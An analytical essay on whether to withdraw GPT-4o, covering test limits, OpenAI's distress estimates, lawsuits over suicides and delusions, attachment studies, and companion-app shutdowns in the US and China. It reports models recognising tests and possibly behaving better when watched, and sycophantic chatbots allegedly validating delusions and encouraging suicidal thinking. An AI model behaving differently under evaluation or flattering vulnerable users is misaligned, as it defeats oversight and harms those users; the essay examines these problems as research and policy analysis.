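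The dated snapshots that remained in the API predate the updates that drew most complaints, so they are a poor guide to either question. Kirgis and colleagues ran their API tests on the alias that tracked ChatGPT's version. OpenAI has since removed that alias, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

A test result may also no longer apply if the company has changed the model behind an API name. Spiral-Bench's creator tested GPT-5's chat version through the API in August 2025 and found that harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API name in early October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar margin. OpenAI's update of 3 October probably explains the change. A decision in November to withdraw the model because of the August result would have been based on a version that OpenAI had already replaced.

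### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they may have given models clues that they were being tested. Their software replaced people's names with invented full names, sometimes with professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat.

OpenAI has measured this kind of recognition in coding tasks by reading models' written reasoning. When it simulated work that its staff had given to AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol showed signs of suspecting a test in 2.56% of cases, GPT-6 Sol in 4.76% and GPT-6 Astra in 8.83%. The rate was 0.75% in the original work. After OpenAI excluded every case in which any of the three models voiced a suspicion, GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Recognition therefore didn't explain that improvement, although a model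 can suspect a test without writing it down.

The same rates may not apply to conversations about suicide. But if newer models recognise emotional tests more often than GPT-4o does, comparing their test results would make the newer models look safer than they are. Researchers can check this by comparing test results with real conversations, which OpenAI can do far more easily than outsiders.

### No published score for withdrawal

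No developer appears to have published a score for sycophancy, delusion or self-harm that would lead it to withdraw a model. OpenAI refers to a "safety bar" for its models' behaviour, but its reports on sensitive conversations give no pass mark. It has also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, but that commitment includes no numerical threshold.

OpenAI publishes thresholds and scores for biology tests. On a test of solving problems in virology experiments, for example, its threshold for High capability is 31%, and GPT-6 Sol scored 50.6%. OpenAI adds safeguards when a model reaches High capability, which it judges from several tests together rather than one score. It could publish similar figures for emotional harm, although the right response to them might be different.

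If OpenAI had set a fixed pass mark in 2025, promising to withdraw any model that gave acceptable replies less than half the time on its mental health test, it would have had to withdraw the August version of GPT-5. It was offering that model as a safer replacement for GPT-4o, and by October retraining had raised its score above 90%. A rule that compared a model with its available replacement would make better use of what these tests measure well. By October 2025, OpenAI could have applied such a rule to GPT-4o, using its clinicians' ratings, and published the failure rates behind them.

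## How much harm happens in real use, and whether the model causes it

Bad replies in tests don't show how much harm a model causes, because only some of the people who receive such replies in real use are harmed. To justify a withdrawal by the harm it would prevent, a developer has to know how many people the model hurts who would have been all right without it. OpenAI has not published that number for GPT-4o, so outsiders have to rely on its estimates of how many users are in distress, a growing number of lawsuits, and studies that were too small to detect rare harm.

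### OpenAI's estimates of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT's users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The last column of the table multiplies each share by the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had that month.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
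| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. The total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to about 3 million people.

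To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, had clinicians review them, and used a system that flags matching conversations in real traffic. It accepted some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. As with routing, false alarms can make up much of the total when the signs are this rare. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of mania, and the system catches 80% of them but also flags 0.03% of everyone else. The measured share is then 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's figure, although three of every seven flagged users are false alarms and the system misses a fifth of the real cases. OpenAI's announcement does not give the system's actual error rates. OpenAI calls the estimates initial and warns that they may change materially.

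OpenAI does not appear to have updated these shares. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new shares. If the earlier shares still held, about 630,000 people a week would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania. In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026).

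### Why distress among users is not harm by the model

Some people in any large population are psychotic or suicidal, and many of them will write to a chatbot if they have one, so it is a mistake to read these figures as a count of ChatGPT's victims. A telephone crisis line would score close to 100% on the same measure, and nobody would conclude that the line makes its callers suicidal.

The figures are even less informative about GPT-4o. OpenAI did not break them down by model, and it produced them when GPT-5 was the default and OpenAI was already routing sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o.

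Two chatbots could also have the same share of users in distress but cause very different amounts of harm. For example, 0.07% of each chatbot's users might be in a manic state, but all of the first chatbot's manic users were ill before they started using it, while half of the second's became ill because it kept them up at night praising their plans. OpenAI's method would give both chatbots the same score. It would also miss people who are harmed without showing any of the listed signs, such as someone who follows bad medical advice.

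Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is a partial exception, because ChatGPT is necessarily part of the cause. OpenAI's definition covers attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, which comes close to a definition of harm. But a flagged user may already have had few relationships, and a conversation log is a poor guide to what their life was like before they used ChatGPT.

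Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't show whether the chatbot causes harm, because illness can also increase use. As the woman with bipolar disorder becomes manic, she sleeps less, has more ideas and wants to talk about them at three in the morning, when only the chatbot is available, so she sends more messages. If the chatbot then tells her that the ideas are brilliant, it may make her worse, and she will write still more. Her log would look much the same whether the chatbot had started the episode, prolonged it or made no difference.

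The benefit of withdrawing GPT-4o depends on which of these possibilities is true. If it started or prolonged episodes, removing it would have prevented harm even among users who then used no chatbot. If it only failed to detect them, removing it would have helped only users who switched to a chatbot that was better at detecting them.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

The lawsuits describe individual cases in much more detail than any statistic, but nearly everything in them is still allegation. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their teenage son, Adam. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, sets out the central allegations in its *Litigation Case Study*. It says that over several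 months ChatGPT went from helping Adam with homework to encouraging his suicidal thinking, mentioned suicide six times as often as he did, and discouraged him from confiding in his family. It also says ChatGPT kept the conversation going as self-harm flags on his account rose tenfold. According to The Decoder, the family accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

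More suits followed that November. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT, after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o, caused the mental illness and suicide of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin. By December, Fortune (2025) had counted seven suits besides the Raines' in which plaintiffs said ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems.

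Other plaintiffs describe people who were already ill. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. The suit that Fortune reported on describes him as already mentally unstable when he encountered ChatGPT with GPT-4o. In a second suit, Soelberg's own estate alleges that the chatbot validated his belief that his mother was spying on him (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In the case closest to the lithium example, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour before he tried to take his own life (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*).

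In February 2026 a California court combined twelve suits for pretrial purposes as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, describes the suits as arising from GPT-4o. On 1 December, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. The Soelberg estate's suit is proceeding separately in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported in April that a judge had refused to pause it because the state proceedings would not resolve all its claims.

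No court appears to have decided whether GPT-4o caused any of these injuries. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, also from 1 December, describes the families as still learning whether they can hold the company legally responsible.

State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight attorneys general mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. They cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that it was trying to manipulate users and build dependence. A state can win a case about misleading claims without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death, so these suits may succeed without resolving the dispute over causation.

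The newest cases complicate the argument against GPT-4o. Charbel Habib alleges that ChatGPT drew his 15-year-old son, Mathias, into philosophical conversations that convinced the boy he was destined to suffer. Mathias died in April 2026, more than two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Another family sued over the 2026 death of their daughter, who had epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If these allegations are true, some of the danger remained after GPT-4o was withdrawn, and the withdrawal prevented less harm than the number of earlier cases suggests.

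### The design-defect theory and OpenAI's defence

Most of the coordinated plaintiffs rely on strict product liability, which requires them to prove that OpenAI's product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury, but not that OpenAI was careless. In California, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits, given the alternatives available. The second test resembles the decision about withdrawal, since both compare a product with something the maker could have offered in its place.

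The families' lawyers say the defect lies in choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that nobody at OpenAI programmed a particular reply, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses the words it does. It may therefore be hard to name the faulty part or to prove that a different design would have worked. But plaintiffs could treat a training decision, such as the thumbs-up reward in the April 2025 update, as the design. That update lasted only days, so plaintiffs whose cases developed over months would have to find similar decisions behind the earlier versions.

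In its defense, OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as "a software-based service", and product liability law does not generally apply to services. In a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a Florida federal court allowed product claims to go ahead because they concerned specific design features. The court was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech that the US Constitution protects. Companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what third parties publish. That law suits social networks better than chatbots, because a chatbot company's own model writes the replies.

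In the Raine case, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argues that he broke the terms of service and ignored several suggestions to seek help, according to Malik in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. In a filing quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI attributes any harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the family quoted selected parts of the chats and the full record includes difficult facts about Adam's mental health and circumstances.

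OpenAI is entitled to have the whole record considered. A few terrible messages from months of conversation can mislead, and an earlier illness is relevant to what caused a death. The claim that the use was unforeseeable is much weaker. OpenAI later estimated that over a million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in ChatGPT, so it is foreseeable that some users will be suicidal. An earlier illness doesn't settle the matter in OpenAI's favour either, because a product can lead a vulnerable person to a suicide that would not otherwise have happened.

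A verdict on one death would not settle whether to withdraw GPT-4o. If a jury found that the model contributed to Adam Raine's death, that would establish that it could do such harm, but not whether another model would have done less across millions of users. The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of harm. It can overstate the harm because lawyers look for strong cases, publicity brings in more of them, and lawsuits don't count the people a chatbot kept alive. It can also miss harm because some families will never have read the conversations that mattered.

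NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, 29, told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts she hid from her therapist, parents and best friend. Without the chatbot, she might have told someone who could have helped, or told no one. Her family can't tell which from the chat log, even if it is complete.

### What studies of chatbot use can detect

Randomly assigning people to different models avoids most of these problems, because on average the groups are equally ill at the start. The best-known attempt comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes it and a second study of how people use ChatGPT.

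In the trial, the MIT team had nearly 1,000 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. It randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used ChatGPT longest each day tended to end up worse off on measures such as loneliness and emotional dependence. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonelier participants may simply have talked to it more. They did assign the voice, and people given the more engaging one did not end up worse off than those given the neutral one or text.

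For the second study, OpenAI ran an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions and surveyed some of the users. Emotional use was rare and concentrated in a small group, even among heavy users. Averages can therefore be misleading, because a model could leave the typical user slightly happier while seriously harming a few people in that group.

The trial provides little evidence about whether OpenAI should have withdrawn GPT-4o. It compared ways of using ChatGPT, but the decision depended on how GPT-4o compared with its successors. The trial was also far too small to detect rare but severe harms. If none of 1,000 participants has a psychotic episode, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or 2.4 million people among 800 million users.

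Detecting rare harm would take an enormous trial. Suppose one model leads to a severe episode in 1 user in 10,000 and another in 2 in 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 235,000 people using each model. A university can't easily recruit that many people, but a company that tests new versions on its own users could.

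The chat logs behind Moore and colleagues' test, mostly of conversations with GPT-4o, show in detail how a chatbot can reinforce a delusion that has already begun. They make harm plausible and suggest which behaviours to look for. They don't show how often the same behaviour leaves people unharmed, because the researchers chose participants who had already suffered.

### The number a withdrawal decision needs

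The harm that a withdrawal prevents is

number of users × (harm rate with the old model − harm rate with whatever they use next)

Published figures allow only a partial estimate of the harm from GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced the model's retirement, perhaps 800,000 people a day still chose it. If they resembled ChatGPT's users in general, 0.15% of them, or 1,200 people, would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning in a week. Clinicians judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations of this kind, but OpenAI has not published how often GPT-4o gave one. If half of the 1,200 would have received an undesired reply from GPT-4o, about 310 fewer people a week would have received one from the newer model. If only a tenth would have, the difference would have been about 60 people. The estimate can't be extended to injuries or deaths because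 nobody has published the chance that such a reply leads to one.

The rest has to rely on assumptions. A serious episode here means a suicide attempt, or psychosis or mania that puts someone in hospital. The rates below are invented. They include episodes that would have happened anyway, but these cancel out when we compare options.

| Option | Serious episodes per 100,000 users a year | Most users move to the newer model | Most users move to a worse rival |
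|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with GPT-4o | 120 | – | – |
| Newer ChatGPT model | 108 | 70% | 30% |
| More sycophantic rival | 130 | 20% | 60% |
| No chatbot | 105 | 10% | 10% |
| **Average rate after withdrawal** | | **112.1** | **120.9** |
| **Change among 800,000 users** | | **63 fewer a year** | **7 more a year** |

If they kept GPT-4o, these 800,000 users would have 960 serious episodes a year. Withdrawing it would prevent 63 of them in the favourable case, so blaming the model for all 960 would overstate the benefit about fifteenfold. In the unfavourable case, withdrawal would cause 7 more episodes, even though GPT-4o's official replacement is safer. If a tenth of users give up chatbots, withdrawal no longer reduces harm overall once about 56% of users move to the rival.

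The benefit of withdrawal also depends on which users move where. Suppose that all the differences in harm between the options fall on a vulnerable 5% of users, or 40,000 people, and that half of them choose the rival, 40% choose the newer model and 10% stop. The overall split can still match the favourable case if most other users choose the newer model, but withdrawal then prevents only about 10 episodes a year instead of 63. A developer that tracked only the average user would overestimate the benefit about sixfold. This is a real possibility for GPT-4o, because the people who depended on it most had the most reason to look for something like it.

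The case for a safer default is stronger than the case for removing an old model from a menu. The new default of August 2025 reached several hundred times as many people as still chose GPT-4o in January 2026, and few of them would have switched to a more sycophantic rival because a default they had never chosen was replaced. If GPT-4o was more harmful than its successor, changing the default probably prevented far more harm than retiring GPT-4o later did, unless the remaining users were at extraordinarily high risk.

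### Rare severe harm and common modest benefit

Withdrawing a model can prevent serious episodes, but it also deprives other users of a model they value. One way to compare the benefit with the loss is to measure both in time in good health. Suppose that a serious episode takes away two years of healthy life on average, because most people recover but some die. Preventing 63 episodes a year then saves 126 years of healthy life, or about 83 minutes for each of 800,000 users. By this measure, OpenAI should keep GPT-4o if its users would, on average, give up more than 83 minutes of healthy life a year to have it instead of the next best model. Many campaigners would surely say they would give up that much.

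Many people will find this conclusion repellent, with some reason. It lets many small pleasures outweigh a death, even though those pleasures mostly go to other people. On a rival view, no number of slightly better short stories can justify a preventable suicide, so a developer should compare severe harms first and count small benefits only when those harms are equal.

Taken strictly, that view would forbid many things that almost everyone accepts, including swimming pools and alcohol, which kill people every year and are allowed because other people enjoy them. We usually tolerate such risks when the people who take them understand them and can refuse them, and when the maker has taken reasonable precautions. GPT-4o met these conditions unevenly. A novelist using it for dialogue could understand the risk well enough, but a man in a manic state whose chatbot was telling him that he had never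 thought more clearly could not. This is a reason to give his injury extra weight, though not infinite weight.

Some users say GPT-4o kept them alive. If they are right, withdrawing the model could also cause severe harm, and the strict view no longer automatically favours withdrawal. These accounts face the same causal problem as the lawsuits. Neither a man who says GPT-4o talked him out of suicide nor a bereaved family can know whether the outcome would have been different with another model. A developer that accepts one kind of testimony and dismisses the other needs a reason that doesn't depend on the decision it prefers.

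### What only developers can find out

OpenAI could answer some of these questions with data it already has. It knows which model wrote each reply and which version each user received in its A/B tests. It could publish its weekly estimates for each model, adjusted for how often the same users had shown signs of distress before switching models.

OpenAI could also have made the retirement an experiment by removing GPT-4o from a randomly chosen half of its users a month or two before the other half. A later difference between the halves would have been due to the removal. The comparison would have covered everyone, including those who left for a rival, if OpenAI had surveyed them afterwards. OpenAI was going to remove the model from everyone anyway, and half of the users would have had longer to prepare, so random removal would have been less callous than it may sound.

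Even this experiment might have been too small to measure the worst outcomes. At the invented rates above, 400,000 people who kept GPT-4o for a year would have about 480 serious episodes, compared with about 448 among 400,000 who lost it. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. OpenAI would have had to rely on more common warning signs, such as the share of users whose messages suggested mania for several weeks in a row. But if a stricter model makes people stop confiding in it, fewer conversations will be flagged even though nobody's health has improved.

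A company's logs also don't record what happens to users. When someone stops writing, the logs don't show whether they died or lost interest. To find out, researchers would have to link accounts to hospital and death records, which would require users' consent and an independent body that people trusted with the data. A company may also hold logs that nobody has read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of staff who could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

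The lawsuits may bring out some of this evidence. The National Law Review notes that documents exchanged before trial and experts' analysis may reveal what other safeguards are feasible. Those documents could also include internal comparisons of harm between GPT-4o and its successors, if OpenAI ever made any. But courts may keep them sealed, as OpenAI asked them to do with Adam Raine's chats, and the cases may well outlast the last GPT-4o snapshots.

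## What user attachment shows, and what withdrawal does to attached users

Nobody can count the people GPT-4o harmed, so both sides of the debate over withdrawing it have used its users' attachment as evidence. Campaigners for keeping it argue that people would not fight for a model that was bad for them. Critics reply that people will defend a model that flatters them whether or not it helps them. Researchers have tested parts of this dispute in experiments comparing how flattering and candid chatbots affect users.

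### Why flattering replies get good ratings

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as someone Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a quarrel. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own over eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

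After these live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot were about 25% more certain that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after flattering ones.

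These ratings may partly reflect a dislike of being told off, because the experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people tended to read them as approval. In the live experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more certain.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary version with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy first, and two told to flatter, either mildly or strongly. About 400 people either discussed policy with one of these versions or got its feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. But the flattering versions scored no better than the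 ordinary one. In a separate test in which a simulated user pushed for wrong answers, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%.

Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version in each study, so they could have missed a small preference for extra flattery. However, *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) also reports a limit to how much flattery people like. Readers rated neutral and affirming replies above critical ones, but their ratings fell when replies became openly sycophantic, and in most conditions they found such replies less warm.

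People seem to dislike contradiction more than they enjoy obvious flattery. Training on ratings therefore tends to produce a model that flatters users as much as it can without their noticing. The April 2025 update fits this pattern, since it did well in OpenAI's A/B test but people mocked it once its flattery became obvious.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies, which bears on whether a developer could keep GPT-4o's warmth and remove its faults. A friendly, human-like tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Taking the user's side had the same effect in either tone. This is encouraging, but participants in that experiment read only one reply, so it can't show whether a model trained to be warm over months of conversation would also learn to agree with users.

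Another of their results counts against relying on disclaimers. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much. A warning specifically about flattery might work better, though the researchers did not test one.

### Attachment over a month

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, talked about itself and showed personal interest in the user. They assigned the versions to participants at random.

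In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the friendly versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. Yet the friendly versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in the future. The friendly versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

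Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" a chatbot more while "liking" it less, a combination known from addiction research. They found it in 23% of participants, and estimate that giving 23 people a friendly version instead of a cold one produces one extra case. That increase is only about 4 percentage points, so the pattern must have been common with the cold versions too. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may have been a response to that loss as much as a sign of a deepening bond.

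Friendliness also differs from sycophancy, and the researchers recruited ordinary adults rather than people looking for a companion. Still, the trial shows that people can become attached to a chatbot without measurable improvement in their lives.

### Evidence that companions help

People who choose companion apps often report larger benefits. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which users of Replika, a companion app, reported less loneliness, greater well-being and fewer suicidal thoughts. It also cites one study with causal evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness.

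Longer studies are less favourable. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either chat with Replika or play word games every day for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the study as having 183 participants and finding no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships compared with the games. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot, which counts against calling companions inherently addictive.

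Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had kept up intensive or companionable use tended to have lower well-being and to spend less time with others in person. Use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 0.15 of a standard deviation less time with others in person, and that difference in time was associated with well-being only about 0.02 of a standard deviation lower. The researchers measured time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so unhappiness may have led people to spend less time with others, rather than the reverse.

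These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a chat can cheer someone up this evening without making them less lonely next month. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the friendly versions improved people's mood straight after a conversation, though by less as the weeks went on. A chatbot could also greatly help someone who is housebound and has nobody else to talk to, even if the average effect is zero among people whom researchers asked to use one.

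Attachment is weak evidence of benefit because people become attached to good and bad companions alike. Suppose users would protest against losing 60% of beneficial companion models and 50% of harmful ones. Someone who began at even odds should respond to a protest by raising their estimate that the model is beneficial from 50% to only about 55%. But the protest is strong evidence that losing the model will hurt users, even if the model never did them any good.

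### Replika and Soulmate

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company removed erotic roleplay in every country without telling users. Companions that had flirted with users bluntly changed the subject. Users reacted so strongly that Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines, according to De Freitas and colleagues. On 24 March, the company let users who had joined before 1 February restore their old companions.

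De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The share of posts that were negative rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had barely moved in the same weeks of the previous year. These figures come from software that classifies the emotion in text, so they are good evidence of distress on the forums but don't measure how many users became ill.

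The researchers also asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. On a 100-point scale, the users expected to mourn their companion (64) less than a pet (75) but more than a favourite brand (47). They expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app or car as at losing Replika. Their mourning therefore seems to be more than a customer's annoyance. But the survey was shared through Replika's official channels, so it probably reached unusually devoted users.

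Replika's company removed one behaviour and left the companions running, but users felt rejected by them. The case is therefore a warning about correcting a model as well as withdrawing one.

The companion app Soulmate shut down in September 2023. Users had about a week's warning, according to Al-Sibai in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. In the days before and after the closure, Banks (2024) asked 58 users open-ended questions. Most described the loss as a metaphorical or literal death, and most coped by saving their companion's persona to re-create it elsewhere. Many planned this with the companion.

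Banks told Scientific American that these users knew the chatbot was not a real person but still regarded their own feelings as real. Syracuse University, where Banks works, reports that a few users were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught. Banks studied 58 volunteers, so the results show the kinds of reaction but not how common each was among Soulmate's users.

### After GPT-4o

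Nobody appears to have published measurements of GPT-4o users' health before and after either removal. Wu's study, the largest of the campaign, covers what people posted. The gap may exist partly because distressed users are hard to find. According to *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026), people who expect others to judge them for grieving over a machine may play down their distress, so later evaluations miss it.

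Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that healthy people might be fine after a model is withdrawn, but that the most attached users could grieve as they would for a friend. She also thought that socially isolated or neurodivergent users might have gained from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot.

What users did next is better documented, although nobody has counted them. Some built their own versions through the API, using the original GPT-4o to train them. Others moved to rival services. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes one user whose companion began on GPT and now runs on Kindroid, a companion app, and another who partly "reincarnated" a companion on Google's Gemini.

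How users respond to losing a companion seems to depend on what they think it is. In Lai's summary of the Soulmate study, people who thought the companion could be moved tried to revive it elsewhere, while those who saw it as part of the app mourned its death as final. GPT-4o's users differed in the same way. One told a forum that GPT-5 would have all the memories of an "AI family" but would not be the same beings, because each model was a different neural network.

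The first group matters most for safety because these users remain attached to the companion while using a service with unknown safeguards. Any of their copies that still depend on GPT-4o in the API will stop working when OpenAI shuts down the last snapshots in January 2027, and their owners will then lose the companion a second time.

### China's removals in July 2026

In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued interim measures on human-like AI services, effective 15 July. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"; 姜, 2026) quotes the main clause, which prohibits providers from excessively catering to users or inducing emotional dependence or addiction in ways that harm users' real relationships. The measures also forbid offering virtual partners or relatives to minors.

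This wording is narrower than some descriptions suggest. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes the policy as a ban on services that "lead to emotional dependence", which could cover any chatbot someone came to love. But the clause 姜 quotes concerns what a provider does to induce dependence, and the ban on virtual partners applies only to minors. On this reading, platforms could have kept offering companions to adults and made them less ingratiating.

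At least two platforms instead removed user-made companions for everyone on the day the measures took effect. Alibaba's Qwen shut its companions down immediately. ByteDance's Doubao, which had 382 million monthly users in June, gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before deleting them on 15 October. Deleting a feature is easier than proving that it doesn't make users dependent, much as Anthropic found it easier to suspend Claude Fable 5 for everyone than to check users' nationality.

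Users' accounts support both sides of the argument about attachment. A postgraduate student named Li told Sixth Tone that her companion had pulled her out of self-doubt, though at one point she was talking to it for more than five hours a day. The account of another woman, Chen, shows that someone can recognise that a companion is bad for them and still want it. She had modelled hers on an ex-boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. It became an addiction that made her cling to the past, and she valued it more than her memories of the real man. She was grief-stricken when she lost it and would gladly pay to have it back.

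Users filed nearly a thousand complaints on consumer sites, gave the replacement apps bad reviews and, in some cases, sued. In mid-August, 姜 reported that the platforms had not responded publicly. Many protesters denied any emotional dependence and said they were defending their "digital intellectual property". Some may have meant it, but because the rules forbid inducing dependence, anyone who admitted to being dependent would have strengthened the case for the removals. This is another reason not to take the motives stated in protest posts at face value, in China or in the campaign for GPT-4o.

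### Ways to soften a withdrawal

No study has randomly assigned users to different kinds of ending, so the evidence for each of the following measures is indirect.

Notice gives people time to say goodbye and make other arrangements, but those who most need it may not see it if the notice period is short. The Chinese platforms announced the removals in early July, less than two weeks ahead. 姜 describes a woman in Shenzhen who was dealing with a death in the family at the time, and when she turned to her companion for comfort, it had been gone for three days. She might have seen the announcement if it had come earlier. A developer could also replace the old chat with a page that explains what happened and how to reach a person who can help.

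Advance notice also has drawbacks, since it prolongs users' dread of the shutdown and gives them time to build copies without safeguards. But Soulmate's users built copies with only a week's warning, so a developer can't rely on short notice to prevent copying.

Users also want to keep their conversations. ChatGPT kept old chats after GPT-4o's retirement, so its users did not have to rush to save them. In China, users did have to rush, and one platform made them select messages for transfer one at a time. One woman paid to export 35,000 messages, and a graduate student at Peking University published a free export tool three days before the deadline. Another user could not transfer anything because someone else had created the character she had talked to for 673 days.

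Developers should offer users a full export of their records, even though it can help them rebuild the companion on a worse service. People try to rebuild it even without an export, and refusing one also takes the records away from users who only want to reread them. The export could perhaps include a plain warning that a copy of the companion elsewhere may behave differently and lack protections.

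The Replika case suggests that whether gradual limits are gentler than a shutdown depends on what the developer limits. De Freitas and colleagues think users grieved because the companion no longer seemed to be the same individual. If so, a developer should reduce the hours a model is available before making it colder. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study came to like a cold chatbot more over a month, but they had never known it as a friendly one.

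Some evidence supports giving users a farewell period. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, compared with roughly 28% of a separate group who had talked to it only once. Few felt worse afterwards, although 15.8% of those who had the coldest version of the chatbot did.

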